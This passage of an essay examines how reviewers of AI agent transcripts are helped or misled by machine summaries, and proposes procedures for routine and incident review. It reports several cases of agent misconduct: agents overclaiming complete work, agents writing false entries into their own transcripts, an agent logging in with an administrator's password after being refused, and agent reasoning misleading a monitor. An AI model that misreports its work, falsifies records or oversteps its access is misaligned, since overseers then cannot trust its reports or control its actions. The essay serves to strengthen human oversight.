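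The list did make people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without it. This may be because the researchers wrote the lists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A summariser that relied on the agent's account without checking it would make the same error.

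People without special help did badly in these studies. They caught about 40% of the hidden defects in short pieces of code and about half of the browsing agent's wrong answers, and the developers in Joshi's study scored 42% with the transcript alone. Real transcripts can be far longer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), whose researchers reviewed chatbot conversations by hand, concludes that a thorough human review of even one transcript is often feasible only with AI assistance. Comparisons between summaries and unaided reading should use these results as the baseline, not a reader who notices everything.

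### Security incidents at Google

Unlike those participants, the analysts in a Google study were professional investigators, and 12 of the 18 had more than ten years' experience with security incidents. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) used 50 real incidents, such as malware infections and phishing attacks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized the investigators' notes on each incident. Analysts then read the notes and compared the machine's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time.

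They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). In 35% of the comparisons, they complained that the machine summary left out something important, and in 42% that it got something wrong. One summary gave the impression that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that the project's owner was working to improve security. Malware was the worst category, with complaints about missing details in 62% of comparisons.

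But the analysts also judged the machine's summary more complete in 41% of comparisons. The original human-written summaries also left out details, including how an attacker got in. This supports using machine summaries, because the realistic alternative is often a summary written by a person in a hurry.

In the next part of the study, analysts corrected machine drafts. Two other analysts then compared 75 corrected drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the corrected drafts in 77% of their judgments and the originals in 11%. But the originals came from busy investigators in 2022 and 2023, while the corrected drafts came from analysts who knew they were in a study, so the comparison doesn't quite show that a person and a machine together write better summaries than a person alone. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from a blank page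 under the same conditions as the corrected drafts.

Correcting a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts changed 27% of the text in the median draft, which they could do because they had the notes. A reviewer who receives an uncorrected summary and doesn't open the record gets all the errors that the analysts removed.

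The Google study measured the quality of summaries, not what readers then believed or decided. Its model dates from 2024, and current models are much better. The notes were also far easier to summarize than an agent's transcript, because an investigator had already picked out what mattered.

The history experiments in *Generating the Past* measured what readers learned and found a benefit. Accurate summaries of agents' runs would very likely inform reviewers too, but experiments with accurate summaries don't show how readers cope with a bad one.

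### A thousand runs and fifty hours

The best argument for summaries is about numbers. Imagine that a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, that ten of the runs are bad, and that reviewers have 50 hours to find them. They could read 50 randomly chosen transcripts at an hour each and notice 90% of the bad runs among them. Or they could spend three minutes on a summary of every run. Suppose that 60% of the summaries of bad runs keep the evidence that something went wrong, and that reviewers notice it 80% of the time. The average number of bad runs they find is then:

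- Transcripts: 10 × (50 ÷ 1,000) × 0.9 = 0.45
- Summaries: 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8

The reviewers find more than ten times as many bad runs with summaries, even though the example's assumptions favor transcripts. The 90% detection rate is much higher than people achieved in the experiments, and many transcripts would take far longer than an hour to read. If each had 300,000 tokens and took 15 hours to read, then each week the reviewers would get through three and find an average of 0.03 bad runs, or about one every eight months.

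The 60% is a guess, and it may be much too high for agents' self-reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 sessions from real developers. On average, a final message referred to about one action in eleven, and messages from sessions that later needed human correction covered no larger a share. Most actions are routine and don't belong in a summary, so this doesn't measure how often important evidence survives. But even if it survived only one time in eleven, reviewers would still find 0.73 bad runs using summaries, compared with 0.45 from reading transcripts. The two methods would find the same number if 5.6% of the summaries kept the evidence.

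False alarms reduce the benefit of summaries more. Reading 1,000 summaries takes the reviewers' whole 50-hour week, leaving no time to check their 4.8 justified suspicions. Suppose they also suspect 2% of the good runs and spend an hour on the transcript of every run they suspect. They would flag about 25 of every 1,000 summaries, so each summary would take 0.05 hours to read and add 0.0246 hours of checking on average. In 50 hours they would get through 670 summaries and, if they notice 90% of the faults in the transcripts they open, confirm 2.9 bad runs. That is still over six times as many as they would find by reading transcripts at random.

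The calculation assumes, however, that evidence goes missing by chance. Suppose instead that three of the ten bad runs have a kind of fault that the summaries always omit, while the evidence survives in six out of seven summaries of the others. The share of summaries that keep the evidence is still about 60% overall, and the total doesn't change:

| | Found by reading 50 transcripts | Found by reading 1,000 summaries |
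|---|---|---|
| Seven bad runs with faults that summaries usually keep | 0.315 | 4.8 |
| Three bad runs with a fault that summaries always omit | 0.135 | 0 |
| All ten bad runs | 0.45 | 4.8 |

Summaries lose their advantage for the kind of fault they omit, and more hours or more careful reviewers wouldn't change that. After 20 weeks, the company would have had 60 runs with that fault. People reading summaries would have found none of them, and their good results with other faults might have convinced them that there were none. People reading 50 transcripts a week would have found 2.7 on average, with a 94% chance of finding at least one. Finding one could be enough, because the company could then tell the summariser to look for that fault.

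Such faults probably exist. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Anyone who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed most of these failures. A separate summariser with the full record could do better, but only if it checked the files the agent opened against the list of required files.

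Separate models also miss certain kinds of problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the AI judge that monitored its quality. In one batch of 100 rounds, the monitoring flagged nothing, while people who read all the transcripts found 23 defects. The judge was good at catching problems within a single turn, such as an invented statistic, but tended to miss those that ran across several turns, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had asked for. Because the human review defined what counted as a defect, the study can't measure how many defects the people missed, but it does show that people who read full transcripts sometimes find whole categories of fault that a machine overlooks.

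### When the result looks right

A real case from a biology laboratory involved a fault that a summary could easily have hidden. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes the fieldwork that Passi and Singh did with a team that tests AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to work out how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to compute averages for each fly and then combine them. Its results fell within the accepted range, and the team first thought it had succeeded.

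When they reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A summary such as "the agent calculated average speeds from the tracking data and saved the results" would have given nobody a reason to object, and checking the results would have seemed to confirm it. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer.

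The case shows that reviewers sometimes need to see how an agent worked, but not that they should read everything. Passi and Singh also describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, or half an hour of reading. They call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that software should draw attention to the signs a person needs to recognise a failure, rather than leave users to face such logs unaided. In the fly case, a line stating how many flies had contributed to the average would have been enough, but somebody would have had to know beforehand that this number mattered.

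In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent takes attention, knowledge of the field and practice in judging the work. When agents take over the work, people get less practice and their attention wanders, so they become less able to oversee the agents. This argument would apply even if every summary were accurate. It goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers may use people's approval to train later models, in which case careless approval could make later agents worse.

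If the paper's argument is right, the trials in which machine help improved people's judgment could be misleading, because they lasted about an hour and most tested people who had learned their skills without the tool. A reviewer who reads only summaries for two years may no longer be able to find their way around a transcript when an incident requires it. The worry is plausible, but this is a position paper and reports no experiment. Much of the research it cites is about people who hand their own work to AI, and dedicated reviewers may be different. Reading logs all day is also tiring, and boredom would wear down the attention of reviewers who had no summaries. The paper recommends better-designed tools and working arrangements, including built-in points where users have to stop and think. Like *The Oversight Fallacy*, which shares an author with it, it doesn't recommend going back to reading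 everything.

### The missing experiment

The evidence favours summaries for searching through many runs. We don't know how much a bad summary harms the judgment of a reviewer who also has the transcript, because nobody seems to have randomly assigned good and bad summaries to reviewers of AI agents. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to read the transcript alone, a summary and then the transcript, or the transcript and then a summary. Half the summaries would be accurate and half flawed. Only half the reviewers in each group could still consult the transcript when giving their verdicts.

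That makes ten groups: two without a summary and eight with one. Each effect would show up in a different comparison:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Accurate summary or none | How much a good summary helps |
| Flawed summary or none | How much a bad summary harms |
| Flawed summary before or after the transcript, with the transcript open | Whether reading the summary first anchors the verdict |
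| Transcript open or closed, after a flawed summary that came second | Whether the record protects reviewers from false memories |

Groups without a summary are needed to separate the benefit of good summaries from the harm of bad ones. The road-sign experiment apparently had no such groups.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of reviewers reach the correct verdict in one group and 75% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

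n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 152

where 0.675 is the average of the two rates. That is about 150 people per group and 1,500 in total if each person judges one run. To find out whether, say, an open transcript reduces the harm from a flawed summary by 15 points, the researchers would have to compare two differences, and each group would need to be about twice as large.

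Few organisations could recruit 1,500 trained reviewers, but each reviewer could judge several runs. If everyone judged ten, and one person's verdicts were only slightly correlated (0.1), about 29 reviewers per group would provide as much information as 150 reviewers judging one run each. But a reviewer who caught one flawed summary would probably distrust the next. Researchers could check for this by analysing first verdicts separately, although 29 per group would reveal only a very large effect.

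The results would be more useful than those of earlier studies if some of the runs were good, so that reviewers couldn't score well by suspecting every run, and if the flaws in the summaries were mistakes that models really make. Omissions and soft wording matter most here, because a swapped road sign is a poor substitute for a phrase like "existing credentials". To test whether reviewers' skills fade, the researchers would also have to bring them back after several months of working with summaries and give them a transcript without one.

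## How should transcript review and incident review be arranged?

Hardly anyone has tested safeguards on people who review agent transcripts. The evidence comes mostly from studies of eyewitnesses, forensic examiners and people who take advice from an AI. Any procedure for transcript reviewers therefore has to be a proposal that combines safeguards that worked in other settings, some much better than others.

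### Warnings help memory but not hindsight

A warning costs almost nothing, and it protects memory better than one might expect. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 studies in which people witnessed an event, met a misleading account of it and received a warning just before the memory test. Eight of the papers allow a full comparison of how often people remembered the original details correctly:

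| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details the account got wrong | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Other details | 74.7% | 71.4% |

The warning cut the gap between the two kinds of detail from 23.2 points to 8.1. The 3.3-point fall in the second row may be chance, but it makes sense that people who distrust an account would also doubt some true details. If the fall is real, a notice on every summary could do more harm than good. When a share p of the details is wrong, the gain is 11.8p and the loss is 3.3(1 − p), so the loss is larger if p is below about 22%, as it probably is in most summaries. This calculation applies to people answering from memory, though, and a reviewer who responds to the warning by opening the transcript loses only time.

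The wording of a warning seems to matter less than one would think. Most of the researchers told people outright that the account contained errors, which the researchers had planted. An organisation usually knows only that a summary may contain errors. Warnings that said only this were not significantly less effective, although there were too few studies to rule out a difference. Discrediting the person behind the account worked no better than other warnings. In three studies, the researchers explained why they had misled people, and the misinformation effect disappeared. An organisation can't copy that exactly, but it can tell reviewers which kinds of error its summariser tends to make.

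Warnings can also make people's confidence more accurate. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), people who were warned were misled less and were less overconfident when they felt most certain. *Protecting against misinformation* tested pairs of people who unknowingly watched different versions of a crime and then discussed it. An extended warning stopped them from adopting each other's details, while two other methods only reduced this. Colleagues who discuss a run before writing their verdicts are in a similar position to these pairs.

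Hindsight bias is harder to correct. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff told some participants about the bias and urged others to work harder at the task, but neither reduced it. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge in case of flooding. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought the precaution necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of a third group who knew about the flood but were told to guard against hindsight. The essay *Hindsight bias* concludes that people have to write down their predictions in advance. After an incident it is too late for the investigator to do that, but a colleague who hasn't heard the outcome still can.

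If everyone already knows the outcome, reviewers can try to imagine a different one. In another study from 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had people read descriptions of scientific experiments. People who were told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to be repeated, than people who were told only that those results were possible. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Someone reviewing the database migration could spend ten minutes writing down how the same login with the administrator's password might have left every order intact.

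### Judging before the help arrives

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. The effect can be strong even when the machine's output is meaningless. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people compared a criminal's face with three candidates. Each candidate had a random similarity score that supposedly came from facial recognition software. People thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. None of the candidates was the right person, but 74% of participants picked one.

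The obvious remedy is to hold back the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others, depending on the design, had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. Buçinca and her co-authors call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice.

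| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the number of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those without AI. It also made no difference to the overall score. If x is the share of correct answers when the AI was right, then 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75x = 0.56 for people who saw the suggestion at once, which gives x = 72%. The same calculation gives 67% for forcing. Forcing may therefore have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, although a difference that small could be chance. That risk is worth taking when reviewing an incident, where accepting a wrong account has serious consequences, but not when reviewing a thousand harmless runs.

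The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. Writing down an answer also doesn't make people stick to it. In Anthropic's trial, when the agent disagreed with data analysts, they often gave up a preference they had already stated. A written first judgment is useful mainly because someone else can see that the reviewer changed their mind and ask why.

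People also liked the forcing designs less, and reviewers tend to find ways around rules that annoy them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. A company should probably reserve forcing for a few decisions.

### Revealing the case in stages

Forensic science has gone furthest in controlling what experts see and when. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a blurred fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. An official inquiry blamed circular reasoning, in which the examiners used Mayfield's clear prints to interpret the blurred one. The psychologist Itiel Dror explains in *Biased and Biasing* that the FBI laboratory moved to a more linear approach partly because of that finding.

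In Dror's method, linear sequential unmasking, examiners study the evidence from the scene before they look at the suspect's material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that applies to any expert and orders the material by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading anything else about the case.

The most objective records of an agent's run are the tool outputs and server logs. The agent's written reasoning is relevant but more likely to bias a reviewer, and it misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a test. A reviewer could therefore read the key actions first with the reasoning hidden, then again with it visible. The reviewer would then turn to interviews, followed by the self-report and the summariser's account, and learn the outcome last.

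Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* responds with a mathematical model by the psychologist William Thompson. In the model, irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for declaring a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection is stronger for reviews of AI agents, because an investigator needs to know the outcome to look for the cause of a loss. Staged disclosure partly answers the objection, because it delays such information instead of withholding it. But much of the case for staged disclosure comes from experiments showing that context biases experts, and these don't measure how much more accurate a staged review would be.

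### Links to the transcript

A summary is easier to check if each claim links to its source, as the labels in AISI's Transect do. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested this with 20 people who read AI-written summaries of medical notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the note beside it. On questions about something the summary had got wrong, people answered 5 of 40 correctly (12.5%) without links and 28 of 40 (70%) with them.

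This is a remarkable improvement, but the test conditions favored the links. The notes were only about 300 words long, and the questions pointed people to the faulty part of the summary, whereas a reviewer of a 400-step run doesn't know which claim to doubt. GPT-4 generated the links, and doctors found only 129 of 159 (81%) completely correct. The doctors also needed 10 to 25 minutes to check everything in a summary of about 150 words. At that pace, a 500-word summary would take about 33 to 83 minutes, even if its source were no harder to search.

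Links to sources generally help readers, but they protect only the reviewers who follow them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, presumably because many readers never checked them.

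Kambhamettu and her colleagues also built the reverse function, which could be more useful for transcripts. The reader holds down a key, and the software highlights every passage in the source that the summary covers, so the unhighlighted text is what the summary left out. A transcript viewer could do the same and list the steps that no sentence in the summary cites, with refusals, logins and deletions at the top. In the migration, the list would include steps 213 to 229, where the agent might have asked for permission. Nobody seems to have tested this on transcripts, and the list would need good filters because it would include nearly every step for a long agent run.

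The form of the summary also matters. In another study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged a browsing agent's answers with three kinds of summary. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 with a linked text and 15 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was used with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative, and a later version of the list did not increase the number of errors caught. The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking, because several accepted a wrong answer when the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process. A summary for reviewers should therefore state what the agent assumed and what it failed to find, as well as what it did.

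### A second summary

When summaries from two different model families disagree, the disagreement shows a reviewer where to look, but it is a weak signal by itself. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, 89.3% of people felt sufficiently informed when the AI summary and the customer reviews agreed, and 80.6% still did when the two conflicted. An organisation that uses two summaries therefore needs a rule that someone opens the transcript wherever they differ.

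A second opinion can also make people too sceptical. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose to ask a peer for a second opinion, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. For routine review, this favours letting reviewers request a second summary over always showing one.

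Two reviewers who read the same summary are less independent than they seem. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial of four people is very weak evidence, and the narrower range might be more accurate. But if a company wants two opinions on a serious run, at least one reviewer should start from the transcript rather than the summary.

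### Routine review

In the earlier example, a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a week, ten of them bad, and its reviewers have 50 hours to check them. An ordinary transcript takes an hour to read. If the reviewers read only summaries and spent an hour following up each suspicion, they would get through 670 runs and confirm 2.9 bad ones on average. A safer arrangement has five parts.

First, reviewers read ten randomly chosen transcripts in full each week, before seeing the summaries. They write down what they find and then compare it with the summaries, so the company can keep estimating what its summariser leaves out. This is the only part of the review that can reveal a fault that summaries always omit, but it works slowly. If three runs in 1,000 have such a fault and readers notice it 90% of the time, reading ten transcripts a week has a 42% chance of revealing it within 20 weeks and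 a 75% chance within a year.

The company can improve those odds if it knows which runs are more likely to contain the fault. Suppose the fault can occur only in the 20% of runs where the agent has access to sensitive systems. Reviewers who read ten transcripts a week from that group would have a 93% chance of finding it within 20 weeks. They should still read a few from the other runs, in case the company is wrong about where the fault can occur.

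Second, an ordinary program without a language model searches all the transcripts for key steps (refusals, new credentials, deletions, payments and messages to outsiders) and moves the runs that contain one to the front of the queue. Language models are less reliable at choosing what people should see. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw the session up to that point and had to identify the decision. The best score was 0.52 out of 1. Language models can add to the list of key steps, but they shouldn't be able to remove anything from it.

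Third, the reviewer reads the summary and opens the key steps, along with the steps around them, before giving a verdict. Displaying the steps above the summary takes no extra work and lets the reviewer see the evidence first. In the migration, the program would flag the refusal at step 212 and the login at step 230, and show everything in between. The reviewer would then know that the agent had found the password in a file before reading the phrase "existing credentials" in the summary.

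Fourth, the reviewer reads the transcript of any run that still looks suspicious. Fifth, the company plants a few errors to find out how many the reviewers catch.

If a fifth of the runs contain a key step and opening it takes three minutes, the 50 hours divide up roughly like this:

| Part | What it protects against | Hours a week | For a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random transcripts, no summary | Faults that summaries always omit | 10 | Keep, but read one or two |
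| Summaries of 345 runs | Bad runs that nobody would otherwise look at | 17 | Skip if people can read every transcript |
| Key steps in 200 of those runs | Anchoring and softened wording | 10 | Keep |
| Transcripts of suspicious runs | False alarms | 11 | Keep |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who no longer notice faults | 2 | Skip below about 20 a year |

The reviewers now see summaries of only about half as many runs as before. If eight of the ten bad runs contain a key step, and reviewers are no better at spotting faults, they would confirm about 3.7 bad runs a week, compared with 2.9 before. If only six of the ten contained one, they would confirm about as many as before. Both numbers are guesses, but the company could replace them with its own after a few months. A team with ten runs a week can read the transcripts instead.

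### Planting errors

Airports check their baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. Researchers also plant errors to study reliance on AI. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller and Pierri (2026) had about 900 people answer questions about videos with an honest AI assistant, a deceptive one or none. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by up to 32%. No study appears to have tried planting errors in the routine review of agents.

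A planted error has to be real, and ordinary checks must not catch it. Sun and colleagues solved a similar problem for software. They made five changes to each of 100 programs, such as replacing a scoring rule that required an exact match with one that accepted similar answers. Each change had to pass all the existing tests and fail a new test written for it. Two rounds of human review then confirmed 468 of the 500 changes.

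For transcripts, the company could start from a version of the migration in which an administrator approves the use of the password at step 225. Someone deletes the approval and every later mention of it, and a colleague checks that nothing else reveals the change. The usual summariser then summarises the edited transcript. If the reviewer passes the run, the company can check the summary to see whether the summariser or the reviewer missed the fault. To test the reviewer alone, the company can leave the transcript unchanged and replace "an administrator's password" with "existing credentials" in the summary.

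It takes months to collect enough results for a useful estimate. At two planted faults a week, a team would see 40 in 20 weeks. If it caught 24 of them, its catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 75%. In a team of five, each reviewer would see only eight, which is too few to judge any one person, so managers shouldn't use the results to rank staff. But the team can use its catch rate to estimate how many real faults it misses. If reviewers found 12 real faults in the runs they checked over the same period, those runs probably contained about 20, or anywhere from 16 to 27. This estimate holds only if planted faults are as hard to notice as real ones, and they are probably easier, because someone has to think of them first.

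Planting errors to test reviewers can backfire. Reviewers may look for the planted errors and pay less attention to anything that doesn't resemble one, or they may shut down a working agent because of an incident that never happened. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, keep a list of them outside the team, and reveal each one as soon as a reviewer has given a verdict. If it also presents half of the planted runs without a summary, it will learn whether its summaries help reviewers.

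### Incident review

Suppose customers complain and the company learns that two hours of orders are missing. One person leads the inquiry. Another, who has heard nothing about the incident, agrees to judge some of the agent's decisions.

The lead investigator should copy the transcript, the agent's notes to itself, the server logs and the backup before anyone restarts anything. Mitchell and her co-authors note that details of an agent's run are spread over components that can change or disappear. The server logs are needed because the transcript may be wrong. METR found that agents had written false entries into theirs. If a model helps with the analysis, the investigator should save its settings and output too. Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the selection of runs, the judging instructions and the software versions, because running the same model again may produce different labels.

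**People should be interviewed before they see a summary.** The person who ordered the migration should write down what they asked for, what access they thought the agent had, and what they remember of the day. Witnesses who fill in a structured form soon after an event usually report more correct details, but also more incorrect ones, so their answers need checking. Many people will already have read the agent's closing message. The investigator can ask which accounts they have read, and when, and warn them that those accounts may contain errors. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, people accepted fewer false details in a recognition test after a similar warning that also told them to rely on their own memory.

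The investigator reads the transcript and builds a timeline of what happened, with step numbers and plain verbs. The timeline should include what the agent read as well as what it did. If the agent opened a guide recommending the administrator account and a notice restricting the billing tables, the timeline should list both. "The server refused access" is a better entry than "the agent ignored a warning", which is already a judgment of the agent's conduct.

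**The second reader should judge the decisions without knowing the outcome.** They receive the transcript in pieces. If the first piece ended at step 230 with a question about the password, they would guess that the password had caused trouble, so the investigator also stops at two ordinary decisions, say at steps 90 and 290. At each stop, the reader writes down what information the agent had, what else it could have done, how likely various results seem and whether the decision was acceptable. The last piece ends before the deletion at step 355, so the missing orders can't influence their judgment of the login, though that judgment may still be wrong.

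**First judgments.** The investigator writes down a provisional cause, a verdict on each decision, and how certain they are. Because they already know how the run ended, they should also explain at this point how it could have ended well.

**The investigator should read the machine accounts only after the timeline is done.** These are the agent's self-report and one or two summaries by other models. The investigator goes through them claim by claim and opens the transcript wherever they differ from the timeline. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes a good format for this. Two staff members separately checked 507 findings by an agent in a workbook. They could accept, edit or reject each finding, give a reason, and add rows for anything the agent had missed. Without the added rows, the workbook would record false claims but not omissions.

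Investigators should log every change of judgment, recording the old judgment, the new one and the transcript step that justifies the change. A machine summary may well lead them to something they overlooked, in which case they can cite the step. If the only reason for the change is that the summary was persuasive, the first judgment should stand.

For a 400-step transcript that takes four hours to read carefully, the costs might be:

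| Step | Distortion it addresses | Hours | When a small team should skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the record | Lost or altered evidence | 1 | Never |
| Interview two people | Altered memory, source confusion | 2 | When nobody witnessed anything relevant |
| Build a timeline | Omissions, lost order | 5 | Never, though it can be short |
| Judge decisions without the outcome | Hindsight and outcome bias | 4 | When everyone knows the outcome, or nobody will be blamed |
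| Record first judgments | Anchoring | 1 | Never |
| Read the machine accounts | The investigator's own oversights | 2 | When the transcript is short enough to read twice |
| Log changes of mind | Anchoring, automation bias | 0.5 | Never |

That comes to 15.5 hours, or about two working days, which is too long to spend on a misnamed file but reasonable for a serious breach. In a team of three, everyone will soon have heard about the missing orders, so the team could borrow a reader from another department who hasn't. Or its members could imagine other ways the incident might have ended, which is weaker but takes only minutes.

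The investigator might call the login an obvious breach while the second reader thinks the guide made it a reasonable mistake. The reader didn't know the outcome, but the investigator has read more of the transcript, so the report should give both judgments and the steps behind them. If the investigator can't point to anything before step 230 that the reader overlooked, hindsight is a likely explanation for the disagreement.

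The procedure fails when the record is too long for anyone to read, as it was in METR's investigation at OpenAI, and machines have to read it first. Investigators can still ask them for facts before conclusions, such as a list of every login with its step number rather than an explanation of why the agents broke in. The second reader can receive the original instruction and a fixed number of steps before each decision, so that nobody who knows the outcome picks the extracts. These measures would limit the influence of a machine's account, but investigators would still rely on the machine to find the relevant steps.

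If a faulty summary has already circulated, someone also has to correct it. *Debriefing works* reports that researchers successfully retracted false news stories by debriefing the study participants who had read them. A company should likewise write to everyone who received the summary, point out the sentence that was wrong and explain what actually happened.
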